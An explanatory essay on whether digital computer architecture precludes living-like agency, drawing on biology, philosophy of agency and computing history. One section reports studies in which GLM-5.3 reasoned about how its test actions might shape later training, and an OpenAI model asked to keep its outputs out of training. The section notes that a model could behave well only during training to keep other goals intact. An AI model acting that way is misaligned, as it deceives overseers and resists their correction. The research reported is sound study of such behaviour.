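# Does computer architecture rule out living-like agency in machines, or is the obstacle only engineering?

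## The stored-program computer, the living cell and the meaning of agency

A system has living-like agency if it acts for goals that arise from its own activity of keeping itself in existence. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar, which feeds the chemistry that constantly rebuilds the bacterium. Without this rebuilding, the bacterium would soon fall apart. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine could act in this way, and in particular whether any program on an ordinary digital computer could. The question is older than today's AI, but it became more pressing when companies began to sell language models as "agents".

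The sceptical case starts from the fact that a cell makes its own parts and dies if it stops working, whereas a conventional computer is built in a factory, keeps its programs separate from the circuits that run them, and can be switched off overnight and restarted. Some writers conclude that nothing running on such a machine could be an agent in the sense that a bacterium is. Others think engineers could change the design, or see no sharp line between machines and living things.

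### How a stored-program computer works

Most computers descend from a plan in von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), drawn up for a single electronic calculator at the University of Pennsylvania. The plan divides the machine into an arithmetic unit, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. It also distinguishes the instructions for a particular problem from the control circuits that carry out any instructions, so the same circuits can solve a different problem when the instructions change.

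A processor of this kind repeats a short cycle, usually of four steps. *The Processor's Execution of Program Instructions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Systems*, explains the steps using an instruction that adds two numbers.

- Fetch: a small counter holds the memory address of the next instruction, and the control unit copies the pattern of bits at that address into the processor.
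- Decode: some of the bits stand for the operation, here addition. Others stand for the registers (storage slots inside the processor) that hold the two numbers, and for the register that will receive the result.
- Execute: the arithmetic unit adds the numbers.
- Write back: the sum goes into its register.

The counter then advances and the cycle repeats, timed by a clock. Some instructions change the counter itself, so the program jumps to another place. This is how programs repeat steps and take different paths under different conditions.

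In a stored-program computer, program and data share one memory. In most designs, the machine treats a pattern of bits as an instruction when the program counter reaches its address; nothing in the pattern itself marks it as one. A program can therefore write another program or overwrite parts of itself. Von Neumann had practical reasons for the shared memory, as the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope explain in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014). ENIAC, the earlier machine, used 11,000 of its almost 18,000 vacuum tubes for a fast memory that was still too small. Using one memory for everything and performing one operation at a time saved parts. The architecture began as a response to the price and unreliability of components in 1945, which is some reason to see it as one design among several.

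The theoretical counterpart of the stored-program computer is the universal Turing machine. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A universal machine is one whose rules let it read a coded description of any other Turing machine from the tape and do what that machine would do. A single fixed mechanism can thus carry out any algorithm, given the right description and enough tape and time. A stored-program computer does the same within the limits of a finite memory. Haigh and colleagues found few references to Turing's theory among the people who built computers in the 1940s, although textbooks often present the stored-program computer as Turing's idea made practical. Computer scientists mostly drew the connection afterwards.

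Machines that are universal in this sense can all compute the same things. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas writes that any computer can emulate any other, though perhaps "glacially" slowly. If two machines built differently can run the same algorithms, a difference in agency between them cannot lie in which problems they can solve. An argument from architecture must therefore rest on a physical difference, such as what makes the parts, what the parts depend on, or what happens when the machine stops.

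In his 1945 plan, von Neumann wanted the machine to perform only one operation at a time. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI in data centres instead have thousands of arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, which consist largely of independent multiplications. But a GPU still fetches stored instructions and moves numbers between a memory and the circuits that work on them. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in that memory like any other data. GPUs are therefore von Neumann machines if the term means a processor that fetches instructions and data from a separate shared memory, but not if it requires one operation at a time. Dive into Systems' *What von Neumann Knew* counts all modern processors as von Neumann machines. The shared-memory definition matters more here, because parallel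 arithmetic does not help a chip produce or repair itself.

### What a cell does to stay a cell

According to the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, a free-living cell such as a bacterium maintains itself through three linked activities. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) builds on his account.

One activity is metabolism, which turns nutrients into proteins, nucleic acids and membrane lipids. A newly made protein is a chain that must fold into the right shape, and often join other proteins in a larger complex, before it can do its job. It folds properly only at the right acidity and salt concentration, so the cell must also maintain an internal environment in which folding and assembly work. Without controlled transport across the membrane, that environment would drift towards the conditions outside. Channels and pumps in the membrane let nutrients in, move salts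 in or out and remove waste.

The pumps are themselves folded proteins made by metabolism. They maintain the milieu in which the products of metabolism fold, including the enzymes that run metabolism. If any of these activities fails for long, the others fail too. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the term autopoiesis for a system's continuous production of its own parts and boundary. A later and more exact notion, closure of constraints, describes the mutual dependence among the structures that channel the processes. The processor's cycle has no such dependence, because adding two numbers changes what is in the registers and leaves the circuits as they were.

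Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, calls DNA literally a program and each ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, a tiny and somewhat random computer. This is consistent with the chemistry above, since a ribosome follows coded instructions and is also something the cell has to make. The disagreement is about which of these facts matters for agency.

### Two senses of agency

In AI, an agent is a system that selects actions towards an objective. The 1995 edition of the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defined an agent even more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The AI sense of the word is thin because it leaves open where the objective comes from and what the system is made of.

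Thin agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, divide it into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A light switch with a motion sensor scores close to zero. On the same scales, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room gets a low but real score, and so does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent.

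The biological sense of agency is stricter. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) states it most explicitly. The paper starts from ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and draws three conditions from this.

Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell produces its own boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that if an agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would be an agent in need of another observer, and so on. This regress shows only that some agents must mark themselves off, not that all must.

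Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be a source of what happens between it and its environment. It is tempting to measure this by energy, but a gliding bird spends very little and is still doing something. Nor does the physics of the fall distinguish a person who dives off a cliff from one who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea of modulation, which they write in three lines (here with the subscripts moved inside the brackets):

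dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S; T), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two lines, each affects the other and neither has a privileged role. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, and p for the conditions that the agent can alter. The third line breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes p over some interval T. The diver's leg muscles make such a change when they take the diver from solid ground into free fall. The formalism's inventors concede that it has a gap, since the modeller can often choose freely what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

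Normativity requires that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the other two conditions but not this one. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food and die. In the simplest organisms, the standard comes from this precariousness, which means that they fall apart unless they keep acting to maintain themselves. Standards from outside do not count, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

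In their full definition, which combines the conditions, an agent is a network of processes that adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. Each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. Cells do not appear in this definition. On this view, being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so a self-sustaining web of habits or of patterns of brain activity might also qualify. The strict sense of agency therefore does not exclude machines by definition, even though it was modelled on living cells.

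### A thermostat, a bacterium and an AI agent

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating when the reading falls below a set point. That is enough to make it an agent under the textbook definition, though it would rank low on the scales of Chai and Railton, beside the light switch. Under the biological conditions it is not an agent, because a factory assembled it, the householder chose the temperature, and a cold room does it no harm.

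The bacterium is an agent in both senses. It detects changes in the concentration of sugar and alters the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that drive it, so that on average it moves towards more sugar. This behaviour involves no planning and ranks low on the thin scales. It is the standard example of passing the biological test, because the sugar sustains the network that does the sensing and swimming. However, the test applies to what the cell is doing, not to the cell as such. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count it as agency when water or sugar seeps through the membrane, however useful the exchange may be.

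A current AI agent reverses the ranking, since in the thin sense it has a much higher grade of agency than a bacterium. It typically consists of a language model, which is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and a software loop around it. The loop feeds the model's output back to it, stores notes, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a programming console. Given a task, the agent can make a plan, carry it out, check the results and revise. Chai and Railton observe that the end goals still come mostly from people, while the system works out the sub-goals and plans.

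Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three biological conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not agents. They argue that a model fails the individuality condition because people and outside tools produce and maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the stored weights, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing. The model fails the normativity condition because training adjusts it to an error measure that its designers chose, and answering badly puts it in no danger of falling apart. Their case is weakest on asymmetry. They describe the model as reactive, with no internal state, but a system that keeps notes and works through a long task after a single request is not reactive in the way a thermostat is. They also grant that feeding the model's output back into it,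 especially within an agent loop, shifts some of the initiative to the model.

Barandiaran and Almendros also acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, as computational theories hold. The dispute is therefore partly about which theory of mind to start from, and better performance will not resolve it. A more capable AI agent has a higher thin profile, but it is no closer to producing itself or having a standard of its own unless its construction also changes.

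Agency in either sense is also distinct from intelligence and consciousness. Jaeger stresses that natural agency needs no cognition or intention, so bacteria can have it. Jaeger also argues that algorithms can have neither general intelligence nor consciousness because they lack agency, but one can reject that argument and still accept the account of agency in bacteria.

### Three strengths of the claim

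The statement that computers cannot be agents as living things are can have three quite different strengths.

In its strongest form, the argument is that no algorithm, on any hardware, could even in principle have living-like agency. Jaeger holds this view and extends it to algorithms that control robots. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had earlier sought a mathematical basis for a similar limit. This view still allows for artificial agents that are not algorithms. Jaeger predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

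An architectural barrier applies to conventional digital computers but not to every machine people could build. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) comes close to this position. It contrasts organisms with machine-learning systems on a "fixed Von Neumann architecture", and proposes research on materials in which information processing and self-maintenance would be physically one. When Barandiaran and Almendros write of architectural limitations, however, they mean mainly the design of the neural network, which is software. A different program on the same computer might escape their objection.

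An engineering obstacle is a problem of cost, materials or know-how that makes something hard to build but not impossible. Agüera y Arcas comes closest to the view that living-like agency in machines faces only this kind of obstacle. If life is a form of computation and any computer can emulate any other, then the obstacles are speed and effort.

Each version needs different support. A barrier of principle requires an argument about algorithms in general, and one program with living-like agency would refute it. A barrier of architecture requires identifying a feature that conventional computers cannot avoid and showing that it makes agency impossible. Those who see only an engineering obstacle need to give some account of what engineers should build. Much of the evidence that sceptics cite is about existing products and is too narrow to establish either barrier. For example, today's AI agents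 get their end goals from users and designers because companies build them that way, which is compatible with all three positions.

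## Self-production and where goals come from

People give an AI agent its end goals, whereas a bacterium seeks sugar without anyone giving it that goal. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference arises because a bacterium produces itself. One can accept that computers do not produce themselves and still doubt that having goals depends on self-production, so the two claims need separate treatment.

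### From autopoiesis to closure of constraints

Maturana and Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the early 1970s from the Greek for "self" and "make". It describes a circular process in which the parts that a cell makes go on to make more parts. A bacterium replaces worn-out enzymes and renews its membrane, so over time most of its molecules change while its organisation stays the same. A thermostat keeps the temperature of a room steady, but it does nothing to maintain itself.

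Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis does not make clear what forms the circle of self-production. Many cycles in nature have nothing to do with life. Water, for example, evaporates, falls as rain, runs to the sea and evaporates again. To separate cells from such cycles, Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes, which alter or consume things, from constraints, which channel processes without being altered by them, as a slope guides a rolling ball.

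In their formal definition, C is a constraint on a process A → B, at a timescale τ, if and only if two conditions hold:

- A turns into B differently with C than without it, for instance faster or in another place.
- The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same over the time τ.

The enzyme lactase meets both conditions. It splits the sugar lactose, which would otherwise break down far too slowly to feed a cell. Lactase changes slightly when it binds the sugar but returns to its original form when it releases the products, so it is a constraint over the time the reaction takes. The lactose is not a constraint, because the reaction consumes it. The timescale matters because the enzyme changes over much shorter periods and falls apart over much longer ones.

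Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart is not a counterexample, although it seems to give up energy to the blood. The energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells, and each beat uses up some of that fuel. The constraint is the heart's architecture of fibres, chambers and electrical pathways, which directs the release of the energy and is almost the same after the beat as before.

Constraints wear out in the long run, so something has to replace them. One constraint, C1, depends on another, C2, when C2 constrains a process that produces the features C1 needs for its own work. This involves two processes, usually on different timescales:

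A1 → B1, with C1 as the constraint, at timescale τ1

A2 → C1, with C2 as the constraint, at timescale τ2

Suppose C1 is lactase. Then A1 is lactose, and B1 is the two simpler sugars that lactase splits it into. A2 is a supply of amino acids, and C2 is a ribosome, which joins the amino acids into new lactase and remains intact to make more.

A set of constraints has closure when each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Ribosomes make enzymes, for example, and enzymes make the building blocks of new ribosomes. The water cycle does not have closure. Mountains force damp air upwards and so affect where rain falls, but the rain does not build the mountains. Closure in this sense requires a constant flow of matter and energy through the system.

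Montévil and Mossio developed their account partly from Rosen's closure to efficient causation, which they find too abstract to apply to real organisms. Their definitions of constraint and dependence do not mention carbon, DNA or evolution, and nothing in them excludes machines in advance.

### A flame and a cell

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that fuels it, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh oxygen. If the flame goes out, both processes stop.

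But the flame did not make the wick or the candle, and it gradually destroys both. The pattern of moving gas could count as a constraint that the burning sustains, but it would be a single structure supporting itself, while a cell has many different structures that produce one another. According to Jaeger, organisms differ in that they use the energy flowing through them to build constraints, which then help to build further constraints.

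Because of this difference, a flame running short of oxygen has no separate part that can change its situation, while a bacterium running short of sugar can use the sensors and flagella its metabolism built to move somewhere with more. Even so, Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call it controversial whether systems like flames have a simpler form of self-determination. Anyone who says that self-maintenance alone creates goals has to explain why a flame does not have the goal of burning.

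### The parts of a cell and the parts of a server

The definitions apply to a computer as easily as to a cell. The table compares three constraints in a bacterium with four in a server that runs a language model.

| Part | What it channels | What makes it | What repairs or replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | A chemical reaction | The cell's ribosomes | The ribosomes make new copies, and other enzymes break down damaged ones |
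| Membrane | The movement of substances in and out | Enzymes that produce lipids | The same enzymes |
| Transporter | The passage of a particular substance through the membrane | Ribosomes, in a cell interior where the protein can fold | The ribosomes make new copies |
| Chip | Electric currents | A semiconductor factory | Technicians install another |
| Power supply | The conversion of mains electricity to the voltage the chip needs | An electronics factory | Technicians install another |
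| Cooling system | The flow of heat away from the chip | A factory | Technicians install new fans or pumps |
| Weights | The steps from the model's input to its output | A training run that engineers set up | Memory circuits refresh them, and engineers can reload a copy |

All four parts of the server are constraints in the strict sense. The power supply resembles the heart, since energy passes through it while its structure stays the same. The weights determine which sentence the model writes, but they do not change while it writes.

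The server contains some dependence between constraints. Its main memory stores each bit of the weights as a small electric charge that leaks away, so a control circuit reads and rewrites the bits many times a second. The stored weights depend on this circuit, but not the reverse, since the circuit would refresh random numbers just as well. The fans and the power supply come closer to a loop, because the supply drives the fans and the fans stop the supply from overheating. However, each only slows the other's wear, and nothing in the server can make a new fan when one fails.

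Montévil and Mossio also contrast organisms with computers, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. This contrast is less decisive than it may seem. Purified enzymes can keep working outside a cell for a long time, which is why manufacturers can put them in washing powder, and chips eventually wear out too. The more important difference is what produces the replacement parts.

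Language models now do some of their own upkeep. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Zhipu prepared its model GLM-5.3-Flash to run on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. An agent running on a related model, GLM-5.3, looked for bottlenecks, proposed improvements and wrote some of the new code. In two weeks the system went from its first run on these chips to handling all of the model's traffic, and its throughput rose by a factor of 3.2. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, said the agent helps to optimise the service that runs it, but that true recursive self-improvement is still far off.

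In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the serving software is a constraint, and part of it now depends on the weights of GLM-5.3. Ordinary servers lack this kind of dependence. But the software is only one of the things the model needs. The agent did not make any of the chips, and engineers worked alongside it throughout.

### Drawing the boundary round the company

So far the system in this comparison has ended at the server's casing. One could instead count the whole company as part of the system. Customers pay for the model's answers, the company uses the money to pay technicians, the technicians replace broken chips, and the chips run the model. Much of what looked like outside help then counts as self-maintenance.

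The company still buys its chips from other firms, but organisms also rely on things they cannot make. The human body, for example, cannot produce vitamin C, which several of its enzymes need. Closure requires only that each constraint depend on at least one other constraint inside the system, so some of what the system needs can come from outside.

Montévil and Mossio use closure, rather than convenience, to decide where a system ends. The boundary should enclose the constraints that depend on one another. By that rule, a server is not a self-producing system, but a company might be. Mossio and Bich accept that symbioses and ecosystems could have closure but consider it highly unlikely outside biology. A company with human staff is an awkward case for them because its most important parts are organisms. However, these people existed before they joined the company and would survive its bankruptcy.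 The company trains them and gives them their roles, but it does not produce them as a cell produces enzymes. A firm in which machines did all the work, including making the chips, would be a stronger candidate for closure.

Even if a company had closure, the agent would be the company. The model would be one of its parts, like an enzyme in a cell, and an enzyme is not an agent just because the cell is one. Widening the boundary to include the company therefore makes self-production easier to find but does not show that the model has goals of its own.

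### The argument from self-production to goals

Each part of a cell exists because other parts keep producing it, and they can do so only while the cell as a whole keeps working. What the cell does therefore affects whether it survives. According to Jaeger, this gives every organism a primary goal, to keep producing itself, and "nobody told it to do so". More specific goals, such as finding sugar, serve this one.

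Mossio and Bich use closure to explain why continued existence should count as a goal and not just as one effect among many. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, so the pumping, unlike the noise, is part of why the heart still exists. If a part exists partly because of what it does, we can say what it is for and when it is working badly.

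Jaeger contrasts this with an algorithm, which gets its instructions, data and target from people. Jaeger accepts that some programs choose between tasks or objectives without supervision, but they still do so on behalf of whoever set them up.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue similarly that a language model has no standard of its own, only one that its designers chose. They accept that training keeps ChatGPT's answers mostly within limits that people find sensible, but they argue that the model is not concerned with getting them right. As evidence, they say that language models notice errors in their earlier text only when a user asks. That evidence is out of date, because models that reason at length before answering now often correct themselves without being asked. Self-correction does not refute the argument about the source of the standard, however, because a model that checks its own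 work may still be applying a standard that its developers chose.

Barandiaran and Almendros do not think every goal has to come from metabolism. Their example is a philosopher struggling to write a paragraph correctly. This goal belongs to a web of habits, interests and plans that makes up the philosopher's identity, and the web persists because the philosopher keeps acting on it. Habits strengthen with use and weaken without it. But a deployed language model's weights normally stay the same however people use it, so acting on a disposition does nothing to preserve that disposition. The difference is less clear during training, when the weights do change.

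### The objection from origins

Natural selection favoured bacteria that sought sugar, and their descendants inherited the machinery for seeking it without choosing that goal. If a system's goals are not its own when they come from something else, then organisms have no goals of their own either.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) shows how serious this objection can be. The paper requires an agent's behaviour to reflect what that individual has experienced and learned. On this account, a cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables qualifies, but a single-celled organism does not, because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is. The paper therefore treats such organisms as self-regulating but not as agents. If the source of its goals were what counted, the bacterium, the standard example of living-like agency,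 would no longer qualify as an agent.

Defenders of self-production can reply that what matters is what a system needs now to keep existing. If chemists assembled a perfect copy of a living bacterium from simple ingredients, the copy would have no ancestors, but it would need sugar just as much as the original, and its flagella would help keep it in existence from the first minute. Montévil and Mossio's definitions fit this reply well because they refer only to how structures depend on one another over given periods, not to how they first arose.

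However, if the origin of a goal does not matter, as this reply implies, then Jaeger's objection that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside" no longer works. The sceptic has to argue instead that the program's continued existence in no way depends on whether it reaches its target.

A commercial AI model's survival depends partly on how well it works, because a good model attracts customers and stays in use, while a bad one soon disappears. A sceptic can object that the model survives only because people decide to keep it, but many living things also depend on human decisions. A farmer feeds a sheepdog because he values its work, for example. But the dog digests its food and uses it to rebuild its own body, whereas the model takes no part in making the chips that its earnings pay for. Living-like agency in the strict sense therefore requires a system to maintain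 itself, as well as to depend on its success for survival.

Self-sacrifice causes a different difficulty. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging does not keep the bee in existence, yet it still seems to be an action. Jaeger explains most such cases by the benefit to relatives. That explains why selection favoured the behaviour, so it appeals to origins again. The alternative is to treat the colony as the self-maintaining system and the bee as one of its parts, but anyone who does so needs a reason not to treat a company and its members the same way.

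### Is learning from reward enough?

Other philosophers think that agency does not require self-production. Their clearest candidates for agency without it are systems trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an update rule makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that these systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

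This view has some support from biology, because animals learn from reward too. It also explains why a learning robot might be an agent while a thermostat is not. Success and failure change how the robot behaves next time, but not how a simple thermostat does.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, make a related distinction without reference to life or to any particular material. They write the behaviour of a system with a fixed rule as

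R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

where I is the input at time t, R is the output, ε is random noise and T is the rule that turns one into the other. In what they call a Class III system, T itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them need be. A language model belongs in this class while reinforcement learning is adjusting its weights. Once the weights are frozen its status is less clear. It applies a fixed rule, but it can write notes that alter how it responds later.

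Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also want agency to be possible without life, but they require more than adjustable rules. In their model, an agent's accessible history, available responses and environment shape its actions and goals, and its actions then change all three. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but that adding a lasting memory and the ability to carry out experiments might make them so. AI agents that keep notes and use tools have since moved in this direction. A system could satisfy this model even if people made and repaired all of its hardware.

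Defenders of self-production object that reward is just a number. Designers could reverse its sign, and the system would learn to pursue the opposite outcome just as successfully and without harming itself. A rat's reward system, by contrast, responds to food and water, which the rat needs to survive. But animals can also pursue rewards that don't help them survive. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, some starving rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation instead of eating.

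Such a rat fails to maintain itself, yet it acts with great persistence. On the reward view, the stimulation has become its goal, which easily explains its behaviour. On the self-production view, the rat is an agent because it has a body to maintain, and this particular behaviour has gone wrong. The reward view is better for predicting what a system will try to do, but the self-production view gives a reason to say that the outcome is good or bad for the system. Living-like agency, as sceptics use the term, requires that outcomes can be good or bad for the system, so learning from reward is enough for some kind of agency but not for this kind.

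### A model that thinks about its own training

A recent observation challenges both views. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, describes transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, the model behind Zhipu's maintenance agent. Although the tests did not mention training or future models, the model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce what it was about to do. In some transcripts it reasoned that a harmful action now could make similar actions more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and took this into account when deciding how to act.

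Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. But a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well only during training, so that training would leave those goals intact. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests by the model to exclude its outputs from training or give them a negative reward.

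A sceptic such as Jaeger could say without contradiction that none of this concerns self-production, since reasoning about training does not build or repair a chip. The objection that training gave the model the goals it protects would be weaker, because evolution gave organisms theirs.

The case is harder for Barandiaran and Almendros, who accept that a self-sustaining web of habits can be the basis of agency. Suppose that a disposition to be honest leads a model to give honest answers during training, and that rewards for those answers strengthen the disposition. The disposition then persists partly because of the actions it causes, much as a habit does. In terms of constraints, the present weights help produce the later weights. This is a real loop, but it falls well short of closure because the update rule, the program that calculates the reward and the computers also constrain the process,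 and none of them depends on the model.

The transcripts also don't show that such a loop occurred. The tests on GLM-5.3 were evaluations, not training, so the model's choices in them could not preserve any of its dispositions. The OpenAI model was in training at the time, so it is a better candidate, but its reasoning about such an effect doesn't establish that it produced one.

Someone who thinks that learning from reward is enough for agency would already count GLM-5.3 as an agent and see its reasoning as a more advanced form of planning. But they would have difficulty saying what its goal is. If the goal were reward, it would be strange for the model to ask for a negative one. Højmark and Newman guess that update-aware reasoning developed from reward-seeking during training. A model that has learned to work out what earns reward may begin to consider what the reward will do to it. It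 could then protect a goal at the expense of reward, and that goal would no longer be simply the target its designers set.

Researchers could test whether a model's disposition helps to maintain itself by training copies of the model with and without update-aware reasoning, then checking whether the disposition survives more often in the copies that act to protect it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework that could help with this, as it measures which training pressures make a model's traits more common. Whether such self-maintenance is a form of self-production depends on whether a pattern in the weights can be a system in its own right, separate from the hardware that stores it.

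## The separation of software from hardware

In addition to his argument from self-production, Jaeger argues that programs cannot be agents because computers keep software separate from hardware and organisms do not. Engineers can copy a model's weights from one server to another and the model will behave the same way on both, but nobody can move a bacterium's metabolism into another body like that. The strength of the argument depends on how computers achieve the separation and on whether cells really lack it.

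### How computers keep software apart

The voltage on a wire in a chip can take any value within a range, and it varies with temperature and electrical noise. Designers make the circuits digital by treating a whole range of voltages as the same bit. In an older standard for 5-volt chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. A chip sending a signal must put out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1, so the signal can pick up 0.4 volts of noise and still arrive as the right bit. Each logic gate, a small group of transistors that combines bits, then puts out a fresh voltage, so small errors disappear at every step instead of adding up. Voltages between the two input ranges have no defined meaning, so chips use a clock partly to give signals time to settle before the next circuit reads them.

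Thresholds do not catch every error. A particle from a cosmic ray, for instance, can flip a bit in memory. Servers guard against this with extra check bits, using a method that Richard Hamming devised at Bell Labs around 1950. A small version protects four bits of data with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and form three overlapping groups:

- Group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
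- Group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The circuit sets the check bits, at positions 1, 2 and 4, so that each group contains an even number of 1s. If the bit at position 6 flips, groups B and C become odd while A stays even. Only position 6 belongs to B and C but not to A, so the circuit can find the error and flip the bit back. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

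The instruction set gives these reliable bits a fixed meaning. It lists the operations a processor must perform, with the bit pattern and exact effect of each. Intel and AMD design their circuits differently but implement largely the same instruction set, so most programs run on either company's processors. IBM made this kind of compatibility a selling point in 1964 with System/360, a family of machines that differed in speed and price but could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew a small machine could buy a larger one without rewriting any software.

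Operating systems and programming languages add further layers. An operating system hides the differences between disks, and a language such as Python lets a programmer write c = a + b without choosing registers for the numbers. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) distinguishes four levels in any computing system: the computation it performs, the algorithm it uses, the architecture that runs the algorithm, and the technology that implements the architecture. One architecture can also implement another, as when a laptop emulates an old games console. However, the levels are not fully independent. For example, hardware with no parts that work as logic gates cannot be a von Neumann machine.

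Even with all these layers, the same program sometimes gives different results on different machines. Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two types of GPU may divide up a long sum differently, and a language model may then choose a different word. This difference comes from the order of the operations rather than the physics of an individual chip. Programmers can fix that order in advance, though the program then runs somewhat more slowly.

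Jaeger mentions the main reason engineers wanted to separate software from hardware, which was to use the same hardware for as many tasks as possible. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), the engineer Adrian Thompson adds that without layers, a designer would need to solve coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the circuit at once. Designers avoid this by breaking the system into parts, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at higher levels.

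In *The Physics of Symbols* (2001), the physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argues that the resulting machine still needs energy, a way to lose heat, and solid parts that keep their shape. He therefore calls the user's impression that it has no physics an illusion. Physical effects in the hardware occasionally alter stored data. In 2014 security researchers showed that a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to change them.

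### From a gene to a working protein

A cell also uses a code. The cell's gene for alanyl-tRNA synthetase, an enzyme that helps it read genes, shows how this code differs from a computer's.

1. Another enzyme copies the gene into messenger RNA, a strand that carries the same information.
2. A ribosome moves along the strand three bases at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or for "stop". The codon GCU, for example, stands for the amino acid alanine.
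3. Small molecules called transfer RNAs do the translating. One part of each matches a codon and another part carries an amino acid, which the ribosome adds to a growing chain.
4. The finished chain folds into a working enzyme.

In *Semantic closure demonstrated by the evolution of a universal constructor architecture*, Clark, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2017) explain that transfer RNAs and the processes around them define what the DNA means. The codon GCU stands for alanine because the transfer RNA that matches it carries alanine, which was attached by the enzyme alanyl-tRNA synthetase. This enzyme is itself the product of a gene, and it is part of the machinery that reads that gene. Because the enzyme contains alanine, a cell needs working copies of it to make new ones.

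Jaeger points out that the genome specifies the order of a protein's amino acids but not how the protein folds, which depends on the cell's internal environment. Insulin manufacture shows that a gene can be moved to another organism without the conditions its protein needs to fold. Since the late 1970s, biotechnologists have put genes for human insulin into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium translates them correctly because it uses the same genetic code as humans. But conditions inside it hinder the chemical bonds that hold insulin in shape, and the chains usually clump together. Manufacturers have to extract the clumps and fold the protein in a separate step.

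### Semantic closure

Pattee bases semantic closure on the epistemic cut, his term for the distinction between a symbol and what it stands for or controls. In a cell, the genes are on one side of the cut and the building of proteins is on the other. DNA works as a memory because its possible sequences have about the same energy, so the laws of physics do not favour one over another. A sequence also stays the same however fast the cell reads it.

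Genes control the making of proteins only with the help of enzymes and RNAs that the cell has already made. The coded instructions build the machinery that reads them, a "self-referent condition" that Pattee calls semantic closure. Since the instructions are useless without that machinery, Pattee also sees a chicken-and-egg problem that makes the origin of life hard to explain.

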